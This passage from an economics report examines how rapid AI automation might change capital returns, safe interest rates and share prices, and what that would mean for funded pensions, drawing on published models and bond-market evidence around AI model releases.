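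These reversals were responses to much smaller cuts than a fast automation shock would require. Sweden changed its formula over a reduction of 4.6 percent, and it had broad agreement across its political parties. In the example above, balancing the system through benefits alone would require a 17 percent cut, even though GDP would be a quarter higher. Retirees would understandably find it hard to accept that the country could no longer afford their pensions.

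De Tavernier and Boulhol reply that it is unfair to compare an automatic cut with no cut at all, because a system that runs short without the rule still has to raise money or reduce pensions, often in a hurry. A government that wants to suspend a rule also has to defend doing so in public. Automatic rules seem to have an advantage when change is slow, such as a labor share that drifts down over 40 years, because small yearly corrections are easier to live with and workers have time to save more or retire later.

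They also warn against using such rules to repair a system that is already short of money, because the cuts come too fast to survive politically. In 2011, Bosworth and Weaver likewise thought a balancing rule would not make sense for Social Security until Congress had closed the existing deficit, which was then 2.2 percent of taxable payroll and is now twice that.

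## Would the return on capital rise or fall

A funded pension's income depends on what its assets earn. If automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, the return on those assets might rise and make up for lower contributions. The return would probably rise at first, but how long it stayed high would depend on how fast people saved and built more machines.

### Four kinds of return

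Suppose a company owns machines that cost $100 million. Other firms would pay $12 million a year to rent them, so the rental rate of capital is 12 percent. The machines lose $5 million of their value each year, so the return after depreciation is 7 percent.

The company also has a patent that lets it charge more than its rivals. Together, the machines and the patent earn $20 million a year, or $15 million after depreciation. If investors require a 7 percent return, the $100 million of machines accounts for $7 million of that, and the other $8 million is profit above the cost of capital. Statisticians who count only the machines as capital would divide $15 million by $100 million and record a return of 15 percent.

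If investors expect the $15 million to continue, they will pay about $214 million for the company (15 ÷ 0.07), so someone who buys shares today earns 7 percent, not 15. The extra $114 million went to whoever owned the shares when investors learned what the patent was worth. The return on an owner's wealth is the year's income plus any change in price, divided by the price at the start of the year.

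A pension fund mostly receives this return on wealth, less taxes and fees. If automation unexpectedly raises profits, the fund gains on the shares it already owns, but money it invests afterward earns only the return investors then require. The fund earns the return on new machines, net of depreciation, only when it pays for them at cost, for example by helping to finance a new data center. Its existing bonds pay the same interest as before.

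The return on companies' capital can differ greatly from the return to investors who buy their shares and bonds. *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that American nonfinancial corporations earned 6.9 percent before tax on their capital in 1982 and 10.7 percent in 2024. Their shares and bonds were worth 47 cents for each dollar of capital in 1982 and $2.54 in 2024. Earnings therefore fell from about 15 percent of the market value of those shares and bonds to about 4 percent, before counting any growth in profits.

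### How investment brings the return back down

If machines can do more of the work, an extra machine earns more. The return after depreciation rises above what savers require, so they finance more machines. As they add machines, each one earns less, and the return falls until savers no longer want to add more.

In a simple economy, the return after depreciation is

r = α × (Y/K) − δ

where α is the capital share, Y is output, K is the stock of capital and δ is the depreciation rate. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, give figures for the United States that show how this works. Capital was worth about three years of output in 1980, depreciation was 5 percent a year, and the capital share rose from 34.5 percent in 1980 to about 43 percent in 2014. The table shows what would happen if the whole rise came from automation:

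| | Capital share | Capital, in years of output | Rental rate | Return after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 34.5% | 3.0 | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| After automation, with no new investment | 43% | 3.0 | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| Savers provide any amount of capital at 6.5% | 43% | 3.7 | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Savers provide more only for a higher return | 43% | 3.5 | 12.2% | 7.2% |

The 9.3 percent return is higher than firms would pay. Moll and colleagues assume that a worker costs 30 percent more than a machine that can do the same task. If the rental rate were 14.3 percent and wages were 13 percent lower, machines would cost at least as much as the workers they replaced, so firms would automate less until more machines became available.

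*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds the same limit in a model that holds the capital stock fixed. The rental rate rises from 15.8 to about 17 percent, and machines that were 20 percent cheaper than workers at a task end up only 3 or 4 percent cheaper. A shortage of machines therefore raises their return but also slows automation.

### When machines can replace workers entirely

Returns normally fall as capital accumulates because each new machine has fewer workers to run it. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* reports that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor well below one, which fits this pattern. The pattern would end under the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe.

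Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes this case with a production function in which AI capital does the same work as people:

Y = A × Kc^α × (L + γKa)^(1 − α)

Kc is conventional capital, such as factories and vehicles, Ka is AI capital, and A is the general level of productivity. Each unit of AI capital does the work of γ workers. Once AI is worth using, firms divide new investment so that both kinds of capital earn the same return. Conventional capital per worker, human or artificial, then stays constant, and so does the return.

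Suppose the capital share of an economy is one third, the rental rate is 12 percent, depreciation is 5 percent and AI is just becoming worth using. The capital stock then quadruples:

| | Start | Machines only equip workers | AI can do workers' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 159 | 200 |
| Wage bill | 67 | 106 | 67 |
| Capital income | 33 | 53 | 133 |
| Rental rate | 12% | 4.8% | 12% |
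| Return after depreciation | 7% | −0.2% | 7% |

In the last column, half of the capital goes into AI that does as much work as the whole human workforce, and the other half doubles the stock of conventional capital. Wages stay the same, and all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

In this example, the return stops falling but doesn't rise, so savers can go on investing at 7 percent. For the return to rise, AI capital has to become more productive. If each unit did twice as much work (a doubling of γ), the rental rate would go up to about 19 percent and the wage would fall by about a fifth. However, Caballero assumes that data, electric power and firms' ability to reorganize eventually limit how much AI capital the economy can use, and beyond that point the return falls again.

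### Why workers might get the whole gain

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, argue that new technology raises the average wage under fairly ordinary conditions. In its simplest form, their argument starts from the fact that workers receive whatever is left of output after capital has been paid:

wage bill = output − (r + δ) × K

New technology raises output from the same labor and capital. Firms also add capital, but the last machine they add earns only what it costs, so this leaves nothing extra for anyone. Therefore

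change in wage bill = gain in output from the technology − K × change in r

If the return on capital doesn't change, workers get the entire gain from automation. Suppose an economy has output of 100, capital of 300 and a wage bill of 65.5, and automation adds 2.5 to output. With the return unchanged, the wage bill rises 3.8 percent to 68. Each percentage point added to the return transfers 3 from workers to capital owners, so an increase of more than 0.83 points would leave workers worse off.

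This is a bad result for anyone hoping that a funded pension will make up for automation. If Caselli and Manning's premises hold, the average wage rises and the return on savings stays where it was. (Pay-as-you-go contributions would do well.) The result depends on several premises:

| Premise | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The interest rate stays constant. | Savers get part of the gain. |
| Doubling labor and capital doubles output, so no other input is scarce. | Owners of the scarce input, such as a rare metal that robots need, get part of the gain. |
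| Companies do not gain market power. | Prices rise further above costs, and wages can fall. |
| Capital goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. | Owners of existing capital gain, and the average wage can fall. |
| People and machines remain different inputs. | Wages can fall to zero, though with perfect competition prices do too. |

If the other premises hold, at least one type of worker must gain even if capital goods become more expensive. If they can also move freely between occupations, all workers gain.

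The condition about capital goods has held for decades. Farhi and Gourio (2018), in *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends*, report that the relative price of capital goods fell 1.8 percent a year from 1984 to 2000 and 1.1 percent a year from 2001 to 2016. A rush to build data centers could reverse this decline for a few years by pushing up the price of equipment.

The weakest premise is that the interest rate stays constant. Caselli and Manning think the rate depends on economic growth and on how patient people are, and they see no reason for technology to change that patience. But they compare economies that have finished adjusting and stopped growing. Rapid automation would raise growth, and the adjustment could last for most of a person's retirement.

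### When saving responds slowly

Moll and colleagues drop the assumption that savers will provide unlimited capital at a constant return. In their model, people build up wealth but sometimes lose or spend all of it, for instance because they die without heirs or their business fails. Newcomers with no wealth have to replace those savings out of their earnings, and they do so only if the return is higher than their impatience requires. The long-run return is

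r = ρ + pσ × (net capital share)

Here ρ measures impatience, p is the yearly chance of losing one's wealth (4.5 percent) and σ measures how much people dislike putting off consumption (2). The net capital share is capital income as a share of total income, both after depreciation. It was 23 percent in 1980, so a return of 6.5 percent implies that ρ is about 4.4 percent.

Automation raises the net capital share to about 31 percent and the return on capital to 7.2 percent. In the full simulation, long-run output is 11 percent higher and the average wage about 1 percent lower. If saving responded without limit, as Caselli and Manning assume, the average wage would rise.

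The same formula gives a rough idea of how high the return could go:

| Labor share | Long-run return after depreciation |
|---|---|
| 65.5% (United States, 1980) | 6.5% |
| 57% (United States, 2014) | 7.2% |
| 45% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 11.0% |
| Close to 0% | 13.4% |

In the extreme 2030 scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labor share falls to about 45 percent, which would put the return less than two percentage points above its 1980 level. These figures apply after saving has fully adjusted, so returns could be higher for some years before then. They would also be higher in the long run if saving responds less than Moll and colleagues assume. In their calibration, an extra percentage point of return eventually increases capital by about 50 percent, and they note that much of the evidence suggests a weaker response.

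Many savers would gain little from the increase. In a two-asset version of the model, only 6.6 percent of households can invest in risky business capital, and the rest hold safe bonds. Automation raises the return on business capital sharply and the return on bonds only slightly, so a pension fund would gain roughly in proportion to its shareholdings.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that the labor share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker, so the same degree of automation can raise wages where capital is plentiful and lower them where it is scarce.

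### Where the extra saving would come from

Aging could offset some of automation's effect on the return on capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) models an economy with workers and retirees in which firms invest in both ordinary and AI capital. Better AI raises all returns because firms want more capital, while longer lives lower returns because people save more for retirement. Both results hold whatever preferences households have. The model leaves out foreign saving, which would probably make both effects smaller in a single country.

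Rising inequality could also lower returns. Caballero assumes that capital owners save more of their income as they get richer, and that workers save nothing. Automation makes the owners richer, so they eventually accept a lower return. In his model, interest rates rise during an investment boom and then fall below their level before the boom.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when automation could continue without any saving by workers. In the earlier example, with a 12 percent rental rate and 5 percent depreciation, growing the capital stock by 3 percent a year requires investment equal to 8 percent of the stock, or two thirds of what capital earns. If owners reinvest only half of those earnings, workers have to finance the rest of the investment. That would take about 8 percent of their wages at the start, and 33 percent after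 capital has quadrupled and wages have stayed flat.

Edhan and Hellman use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which owners can pay for all investment without workers' saving. Before that point, a fall in workers' saving, including their pension contributions, would slow the building of machines.

### Why returns could disappoint

Competition might force companies to pass the savings from automation on to customers, as in RAND's case of cheap AI. Retirees would then benefit through lower prices rather than through their pension funds.

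The machines might also become obsolete quickly. A server that rents for 30 percent of its price each year and lasts five years earns 10 percent after depreciation. If better chips make it worthless after three years, it loses 3 percent a year.

Obsolescence can shrink the capital stock. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models automation that makes older equipment wear out faster. In his adverse scenario, which he presents as a stress test, depreciation rises from 6 to about 18 percent a year, a small group owns most of the gains, and the economy ends up with less capital than it would have without automation. With higher productivity, less obsolescence and broader ownership, capital grows instead. He places the current US economy near the boundary between the two outcomes.

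Bayraktar also distinguishes the return on machines from the return households receive. Firms save money when machines take over paid tasks, but households get only the part of those savings that goes to companies they own. If foreigners or a few founders own the automating companies, the average saver's return can stay low even if the machines are very productive.

Investors might build too much AI capital. In Caballero's model, they overestimate what it will earn, so its price rises and firms invest heavily. When the price falls back, the data centers remain, and if firms have built enough of them, wages end up higher. Anyone who bought during the boom, including a pension fund, takes the loss. At a rental rate of 12 percent and 5 percent depreciation, an investor who pays $1.50 for each dollar of equipment earns 3 percent a year instead of 7, and loses a third of the money when the price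 returns to cost.

American data show some signs of lower returns in the industries closest to software. The return on capital in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, fell from 13.5 percent in 2019 to 10.9 percent in 2024, the lowest since 2002. In current prices, the sector's capital stock grew by 47 percent over those five years and its operating surplus by only 18 percent. This may have little to do with AI, since the data end before most of the AI investment boom.

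### The record since 1980

The United States has already had several decades in which the labor share fell. Farhi and Gourio compare two halves of that period:

| Average | 1984–2000 | 2001–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share, nonfarm business | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| Ten-year government bond, after inflation | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Return on business capital, before tax | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| Return on all capital including housing, before tax | 6.1% | 7.2% |
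| Investment as a share of the capital stock | 8.1% | 7.2% |

Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas likewise find that the return on safe government debt fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2016, while the return on productive capital was stable or rose slightly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that nonfinancial corporations earned a pre-tax return of between 6.9 and 11.4 percent in every year since 1970. The return was 13.6 percent in the mid-1960s, although the labor share was higher then than it is now.

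This record is consistent with automation, which widens the gap between the return on business capital and the return on safe bonds in the model of Moll and colleagues. But higher markups or lower taxes on capital would also widen the gap in their model. Farhi and Gourio attribute the growing gap mainly to more market power and greater economic risk, and find little role for technical change. Unmeasured intangible assets also explain part of it.

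The fall in investment also suggests that automation was not the only cause. If new machines had become much more profitable while borrowing became cheaper, firms should have invested more. Market power would explain why they didn't, because a company that has it can earn a high average return on its existing business while gaining little from expanding.

Pension funds would have gained much less from this than wealthy investors. Moll and colleagues estimate that the richest investors borrow about 30 cents for each dollar of their own that they invest. Taking the returns in the table at face value, such an investor would have earned about 10.0 percent a year in the first period and 13.3 percent in the second. A fund with 60 percent in business capital and 40 percent in ten-year bonds would have earned 6.7 percent in both, because lower interest on the bonds canceled the higher return on capital.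 (These are not actual investment results, which also depend on share and bond prices. Moll and colleagues' own estimate is that the return on rich investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 points.)

Funds that hold only listed companies may have done worse than the national figures imply. *Profit Puzzles* (Davis, Sollaci and Traina, 2022) finds that the profit rates of listed American firms have halved since 1980 while those of private firms have doubled. The paper is preliminary, and it calculates the private figure by subtracting listed firms from the national total, so any error in the listed figure also affects the private one. In the Forethought interview *will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell also discusses how returns are moving out of public markets and already concentrating wealth.

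## Would interest rates rise or fall

Pension funds also lend money, mostly to governments. These loans return close to the safe interest rate, which is the inflation-adjusted return on an asset with almost no default risk. A retiree who puts $500,000 into such loans and spends the money evenly over 30 years gets about $16,700 a year if the safe rate is zero, $25,500 if it is 3 percent and $62,100 if it is 12 percent. Economists' models of advanced AI produce rates at both ends of this range.

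### How growth sets the rate

The standard theory starts with a person deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year. If she lends it, she consumes one dollar less now and 1 + r dollars more next year, where r is the interest rate. An extra dollar matters less to her the more she already consumes. The curvature of utility, written σ (the same σ as in the formula of Moll and colleagues), measures how quickly the dollar loses value to her as her consumption rises. When her consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her if σ is 1 and a quarter as much if σ is 2.

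She is also impatient, so she discounts next year's satisfaction at a rate ρ. If her consumption grows at a rate g, she is content neither to lend more nor to borrow more when the dollar she gives up is worth exactly as much to her as the money she gets back:

1 = (1 + r) × (1 + g)^(−σ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

Solving for the interest rate gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ, which for small numbers is close to

r = ρ + σg

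At any lower rate, people who expect to be richer would want to borrow against their future income, and the rate would rise until they stopped. With impatience of 1 percent and a curvature of 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a safe rate of 3 percent, and growth of 11 percent gives 12 percent. The table uses the exact formula:

| Growth of consumption per year | Safe rate if curvature is 1 | Safe rate if curvature is 2 |
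|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 11% | 12% | 24% |
| 30% | 31% | 71% |

The formula assumes that a worker knows how fast her consumption will grow. Suppose instead that she has a curvature of 1, a 90 percent chance of consuming the same amount next year, and a 10 percent chance of consuming half as much. Her consumption will fall by 5 percent on average. If she were certain of a 5 percent fall, she would accept an interest rate of −4 percent. The risk lowers that rate to −8 percent, because an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her if her consumption halved. Economists call the extra saving that this risk encourages precautionary saving.

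Rapid automation could bring both faster growth, which raises the safe rate, and greater fear of losing income, which lowers it.

### The case for higher rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term rates whether people expect it to go well or badly. In their good case, world output grows by more than 30 percent a year, so people expect to be much richer and see little reason to save. In their bad case, AI kills everyone, and savings are useless to the dead. A yearly chance of extinction δ works just like impatience:

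r = ρ + δ + σg

A 5 percent chance per year therefore adds about five points to the rate.

If this is right, low long-term rates mean investors expect neither outcome soon. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument online in January 2023, inflation-adjusted rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away, or else that markets were badly underestimating it.

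Their argument depends on growth expectations affecting interest rates, and they offer three kinds of evidence for this. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher long-term rates on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar link in 89 countries by combining ordinary bond yields with professional inflation forecasts. They also found that rates responded to surges in patenting, which raise expected growth for reasons that have little to do with the bond market.

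This evidence is good enough to show that the link exists in ordinary times, but much too limited to show how rates would respond to growth of 30 percent. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their bond observations overlap. Their American data run from 1999 to 2022, so only four starting years have a full 20 years of growth after them. Other economists have found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and rates, though mostly with short-term rates or rougher measures of inflation. Over a few years, higher rates can easily accompany slower growth, because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy.

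The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", because people can get either more of the goods they already have or new goods. A tenth pair of shoes is worth little to someone who owns nine, so growth of the first kind makes saving less attractive. But someone who expects a cure for dementia to go on sale in 15 years has a strong reason to save for it. If AI mostly produces things that don't exist yet, the curvature in the formula overstates how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

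### One economist, two opposite answers

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes an economy in which AI will one day do people's work and whoever controls the AI will receive the income from it. How much AI labor a household controls depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth before then.

The race to save for a claim on future AI labor raises interest rates, even though more saving usually lowers them. Suppose a machine earns 3 percent a year, and its owner also values the resulting claim on future AI labor at 9 percent of the machine's price. A bond without such a claim must pay about 12 percent to attract buyers. The consumption formula also implies a high rate. According to an online summary of *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, people who save heavily consume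 less in the short term, and their consumption later rises because they have built up more capital. In the formula, such fast consumption growth requires a high interest rate.

In Maresca's main scenarios, households compete to save because greater wealth would bring them a larger share of AI labor. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition, and they rise well before anyone invents the technology. Households gain little from competing, since nobody's share goes up if they all save equally hard.

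Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reprints the abstract of a 2026 paper by Maresca that finds the opposite. In the paper, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year. The simple formula would then give an interest rate of 12 percent, but the safe rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the expected return on shares minus the safe rate, rises from 6 to more than 20 percent.

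Workers in this model depend on their wages and can't invest in risky assets such as shares. When AI threatens their income, they "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted by Byron Gilliam in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*). All of these savings go into safe assets, so the safe rate falls.

A simplified example with two groups (much cruder than Maresca's model) shows how this can happen while the economy booms. Workers consume 60 and owners of capital consume 40. The next year, total consumption grows by 11 percent, but workers' consumption falls by 1 percent:

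| | This year | Next year | Growth | Rate at which the group would neither lend nor borrow more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | 59.4 | −1% | 0% |
| Owners | 40 | 51.6 | +29% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100 | 111 | +11% | 12% |

If the two groups could lend to each other freely, workers would lend, owners would borrow, and the rate would settle at 12 percent. Consumption would then grow by 11 percent for both groups. If workers can only compete with each other for a limited supply of safe bonds, the rate falls to zero. This also requires something to stop owners from borrowing at zero to buy more shares, such as the risk of the shares or a limit on how much owners can borrow.

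Both of Maresca's papers assume that income shifts from labor to AI and that households save more as a result. Whether interest rates rise or fall depends on what households can buy. If saving gives them a claim on AI income, they compete for that claim, and safe bonds must offer higher interest rates. If workers can buy only safe assets, they bid up the price of those assets, which lowers interest rates. Maresca writes that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

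A funded pension that holds shares is one of the main ways for workers to get a claim on company profits. Americans, with their large pension funds, are better placed to get one than Italians. But many workers in both countries own few shares or none, and bonds trade worldwide, so if people without access to shares save in bonds out of fear, they could hold down interest rates even for those with access.

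Maresca's 2026 paper also weakens the case for using bond yields to forecast automation. In its model, the prospect of AI lowers yields on bonds of every maturity, but only slightly, even if companies adopt the technology very quickly. Yields could therefore look almost normal even to an investor who was certain that AI would soon do most work. Chow and colleagues' extinction case doesn't help here either, because people who lose their wages badly need savings, while nobody needs them after extinction.

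### What bond markets did when AI improved

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around major AI model releases. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures. The paper covers the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Andrews and Farboodi preferred bonds to shares because a share price also depends on the company's future profits.

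Long-term yields fell around these releases and were still lower six weeks afterward. At some maturities, the average fall from six weeks before a release exceeded 0.1 percentage points. The decline typically began two to three weeks before the release, possibly because some outside experts had already tried the model. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

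Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news from disappointments. The forecast date for artificial general intelligence moved closer at the time of 17 of the releases and further away at the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group, and yields hardly changed around the second.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and the six-week windows overlap heavily because 16 of the dates are in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often these produced an equally extreme change:

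| | Three weeks either side | Six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 4% | 13% |
| The 17 releases that brought forecasts forward | 0.7% | 4% |

These figures already allow for the number of maturities tested. A test that keeps the release dates but shifts the bond data in time gives weaker results, 3 and 12 percent for the 17 releases. The pattern holds when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any one release, and its direction stays the same when they leave out two or three. The evidence is fairly convincing for a fall over three weeks but less so for its persistence over six.

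The investment firm PIMCO did a similar exercise with 43 release days, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* uses the inflation-adjusted rate that investors expect for a five-year period starting five years ahead. That rate fell by about one percentage point in total on the release days but rose by about one point over the whole period since January 2023. Most of the releases are the same as in the earlier exercise, so this is hardly independent evidence. It does show that other forces pushed the rate up by about two points, twice as much as it fell on release days.

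### What could explain the fall

The fall in yields is strange under the standard formula, which implies that yields should fall only if investors expect slower growth, more uncertainty about growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi could rule out changed odds of an extreme outcome as the whole explanation. Such an outcome would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so changed odds would move their prices in proportion, but long-term ordinary bonds gained more. Uncertainty about growth seemed to play little part.

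With a curvature of 2, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases this comes to 1.47 points, which is most of the growth that rich countries normally expect. If the odds of an extreme outcome did all the work, the yearly probability would have had to fall by 2.93 points in total. Unless other news was raising it in the meantime, investors must have started at 2.93 percent or more, which compounds to a 59 percent chance within 30 years. Neither is believable, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves look for other explanations:

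| Explanation | Why good AI news would lower yields | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose out (Maresca) | The people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less, although the economy grows faster | No direct test |
| The rich save more (Caballero) | Gains go to wealthy people, who save a larger share of them | No direct test, but compatible with rising consumption for everyone |
| Safer government debt (Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron) | Growth raises tax revenue, so investors demand less compensation for the risk of US debt | The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved |

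The price of default insurance did not change, which counts against the third explanation but doesn't refute it. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. It thinks better public finances could be part of why the premium fell. PIMCO also suggests that households facing job losses are saving more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi's finding about uncertainty doesn't contradict this, because their formula measures uncertainty about the whole country's consumption. A worker can face a large risk of losing her job even when total consumption is easy to predict.

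The three explanations also imply that disappointing releases should raise yields, but they didn't. The disappointments may have been mild. The average probability on Metaculus that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose around both groups of releases, by 0.5 points for the 13 disappointments and 1.3 points for the others.

Daniel Björkegren, building on the first version of the paper, found that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but nobody has tested that.

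Andrews and Farboodi reasonably conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the bond market, which has no direct connection with AI companies. But a pension fund can't infer from this whether rates will be high or low once the technology arrives, since lower yields could mean slower growth or a boom that doesn't benefit most bond buyers.

### Borrowing, debt and foreign money

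Companies that build data centers need money years before the centers earn anything, and their borrowing pushes interest rates up. Andrews and Farboodi note that this is the usual reason for expecting AI to raise rates, but their bond data show rates falling around AI model releases. Their method only measures changes close to a release, so it could miss the effect of construction borrowing, which goes on all year.

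According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, AI investment has been adding to costs across the economy, for example by raising the price of memory chips. The blog argues that the long-run effect on interest rates depends on whether AI raises output once or makes it grow faster permanently. The formula illustrates the difference, assuming a curvature of 1. If AI lifts consumption by 10 percent over ten years and growth then returns to normal, one-year rates are about one percentage point higher for a decade, but the 30-year average is only about 0.3 points higher. If growth is permanently one point faster, the 30-year average is a full point higher.

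Policymakers disagree about the direction of interest rates even over the next few years. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to lower prices and has called it "structurally disinflationary". He, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the economist Stephen Miran have argued that this justifies lower rates. Krugman rejects the argument in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*, though he accepts that AI could reduce production costs. The dispute is mostly about the short-term rate that the central bank sets. Pension funds that hold bonds for decades are affected much more by how saving and investment change long-term rates.

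Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, quoted in MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*, said that strong investment may have raised the neutral rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. She said the increase could reverse once the productivity gains arrive, or if a larger share of income goes to the well-off. Caballero's model of an investment boom also has a rise followed by a fall.

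The government competes for the same savings. Federal debt has grown from $4.5 trillion to $31 trillion since 2007, and yearly interest costs exceed $1 trillion, according to Huxiu's *30年期美债收益率持续飙升，市场担忧美国财政赤字与通胀* (2026), a Chinese report on the Treasury market. The report adds that AI companies have issued more than $50 billion of bonds, which gives pension funds and insurers, the traditional buyers of long-term government debt, an alternative. A productivity boom would eventually reduce the debt, as in the scenarios of Dynan and colleagues, but that would take decades and the government is already borrowing.

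Foreign saving can soften these effects. If the United States were the only country building data centers, foreigners could finance much of the construction, and American rates would rise less. If many countries invest at once, they compete for the same pool of savings, and aging changes the size of that pool. Foreign workers who fear for their jobs could also buy American bonds, which would spread the low rates in Maresca's second paper across borders. Ma (2026), in *US 30-year Treasury streak*, reported in July that investors were asking whether high American borrowing costs were temporary or lasting.

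### Where long-term yields stand

Inflation-adjusted yields on US government bonds are high compared with the past 15 years and have risen quickly during 2026. On December 3, ten-year inflation-protected bonds closed at a yield of 2.93 percent and 30-year ones at 3.31 percent, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report. Ordinary ten-year and 30-year bonds, whose payments aren't adjusted for inflation, yielded 5.07 and 5.42 percent.

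| | 30-year inflation-adjusted yield |
|---|---|
| November 2021 (record low) | −0.44% |
| December 2025 (monthly average) | 2.58% |
| April 2026 (monthly average) | 2.66% |
| June 11, 2026 | 2.72% |
| December 3, 2026 | 3.31% |

(The monthly averages come from the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, and the figures for 2021 and June 2026 from Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, a data site.)

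Inflation explains little of this year's rise in ten-year yields. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the increase between February and September was in the inflation-adjusted part. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the ten-year yield and found that much of the 2026 increase reflects higher expected short-term rates. The models disagree about the role of the term premium. Richmond's *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007* (2026) attributes the rise in the 30-year yield to the combination of AI spending and federal deficits.

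A bond's price depends mostly on the outcomes in which its buyers are poor, because money is worth most to them then. A 30-year yield of 3.31 percent is therefore weaker evidence against expected growth of 11 percent than it seems. Suppose the safe rate is 3 percent without transformative AI and 12 percent with it, and investors think each rate is equally likely to last for the next 30 years. The 30-year yield would then be about 5.1 percent, well below the midpoint of 7.5 percent. By the same calculation, a yield of 3.31 percent implies that investors see about a 9 percent chance of transformative AI.

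That 9 percent is fragile because it assumes the rate would otherwise be 3 percent. The 30-year yield has averaged 1.14 percent, according to Multpl, so the formula with these values has been off by almost two points for most of the period. The rise since December 2025 is only 0.7 points. Deficits, data center borrowing and expectations about the Federal Reserve could have caused it even if no investor had changed their mind about AI. If Maresca's second paper is right, a stronger belief in AI would have slightly reduced it.

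## What would happen to share prices

Most funded pensions hold shares as well as bonds. Faster growth raises future dividends, which makes shares worth more, but it also raises the return that investors require, which makes each future dividend worth less today.

### The price of a growing dividend

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $4 next year, the dividend will then grow by 2 percent a year forever, and investors require a return of 6 percent. At a price of $100, a buyer earns 4 percent from the dividend and 2 percent from the share price, which rises in step with the dividend. That adds up to the required 6 percent, so $100 is the price. In general,

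price = next dividend / (required return − dividend growth)

The price-dividend ratio (the price divided by the yearly dividend) is 1 / (0.06 − 0.02) = 25.

Now let growth rise by 3 points, to 5 percent. If investors still required 6 percent, the ratio would jump to 100. But people who expect to be richer are less willing to save, so by the consumption-growth rule the required return rises by 3 points times the curvature of utility:

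| Curvature | Required return | Ratio if the boom lasts forever | Ratio if the boom lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 40 | 28 |
| 1 | 9% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 12% | 14 | 20 |

The two effects cancel when the curvature is 1. Moll and colleagues use 2 in their model of automation, and at that value a boom lowers share prices relative to dividends.

The table assumes that dividends grow as fast as consumption. If automation moved income from wages to profits, dividends would grow faster for a time, but not forever, because profits would eventually take up the whole of national income. It is therefore easier to treat the shift as a single jump. In the country where automation raised GDP from 100 to 125, capital income rose from 40 to 75. If dividends rose in the same proportion, the $4 dividend would become $7.50, and at a price-dividend ratio of 25 the share price would rise from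 $100 to $187.50.

As with the company that owned a patent, only people who already hold the share get this gain of 88 percent. So a 60-year-old with a full pension account would do well, and a 25-year-old who has yet to save would get nothing from the jump. (The 88 percent is an upper limit, since part of the extra capital income would go to whoever paid for the new machines.)

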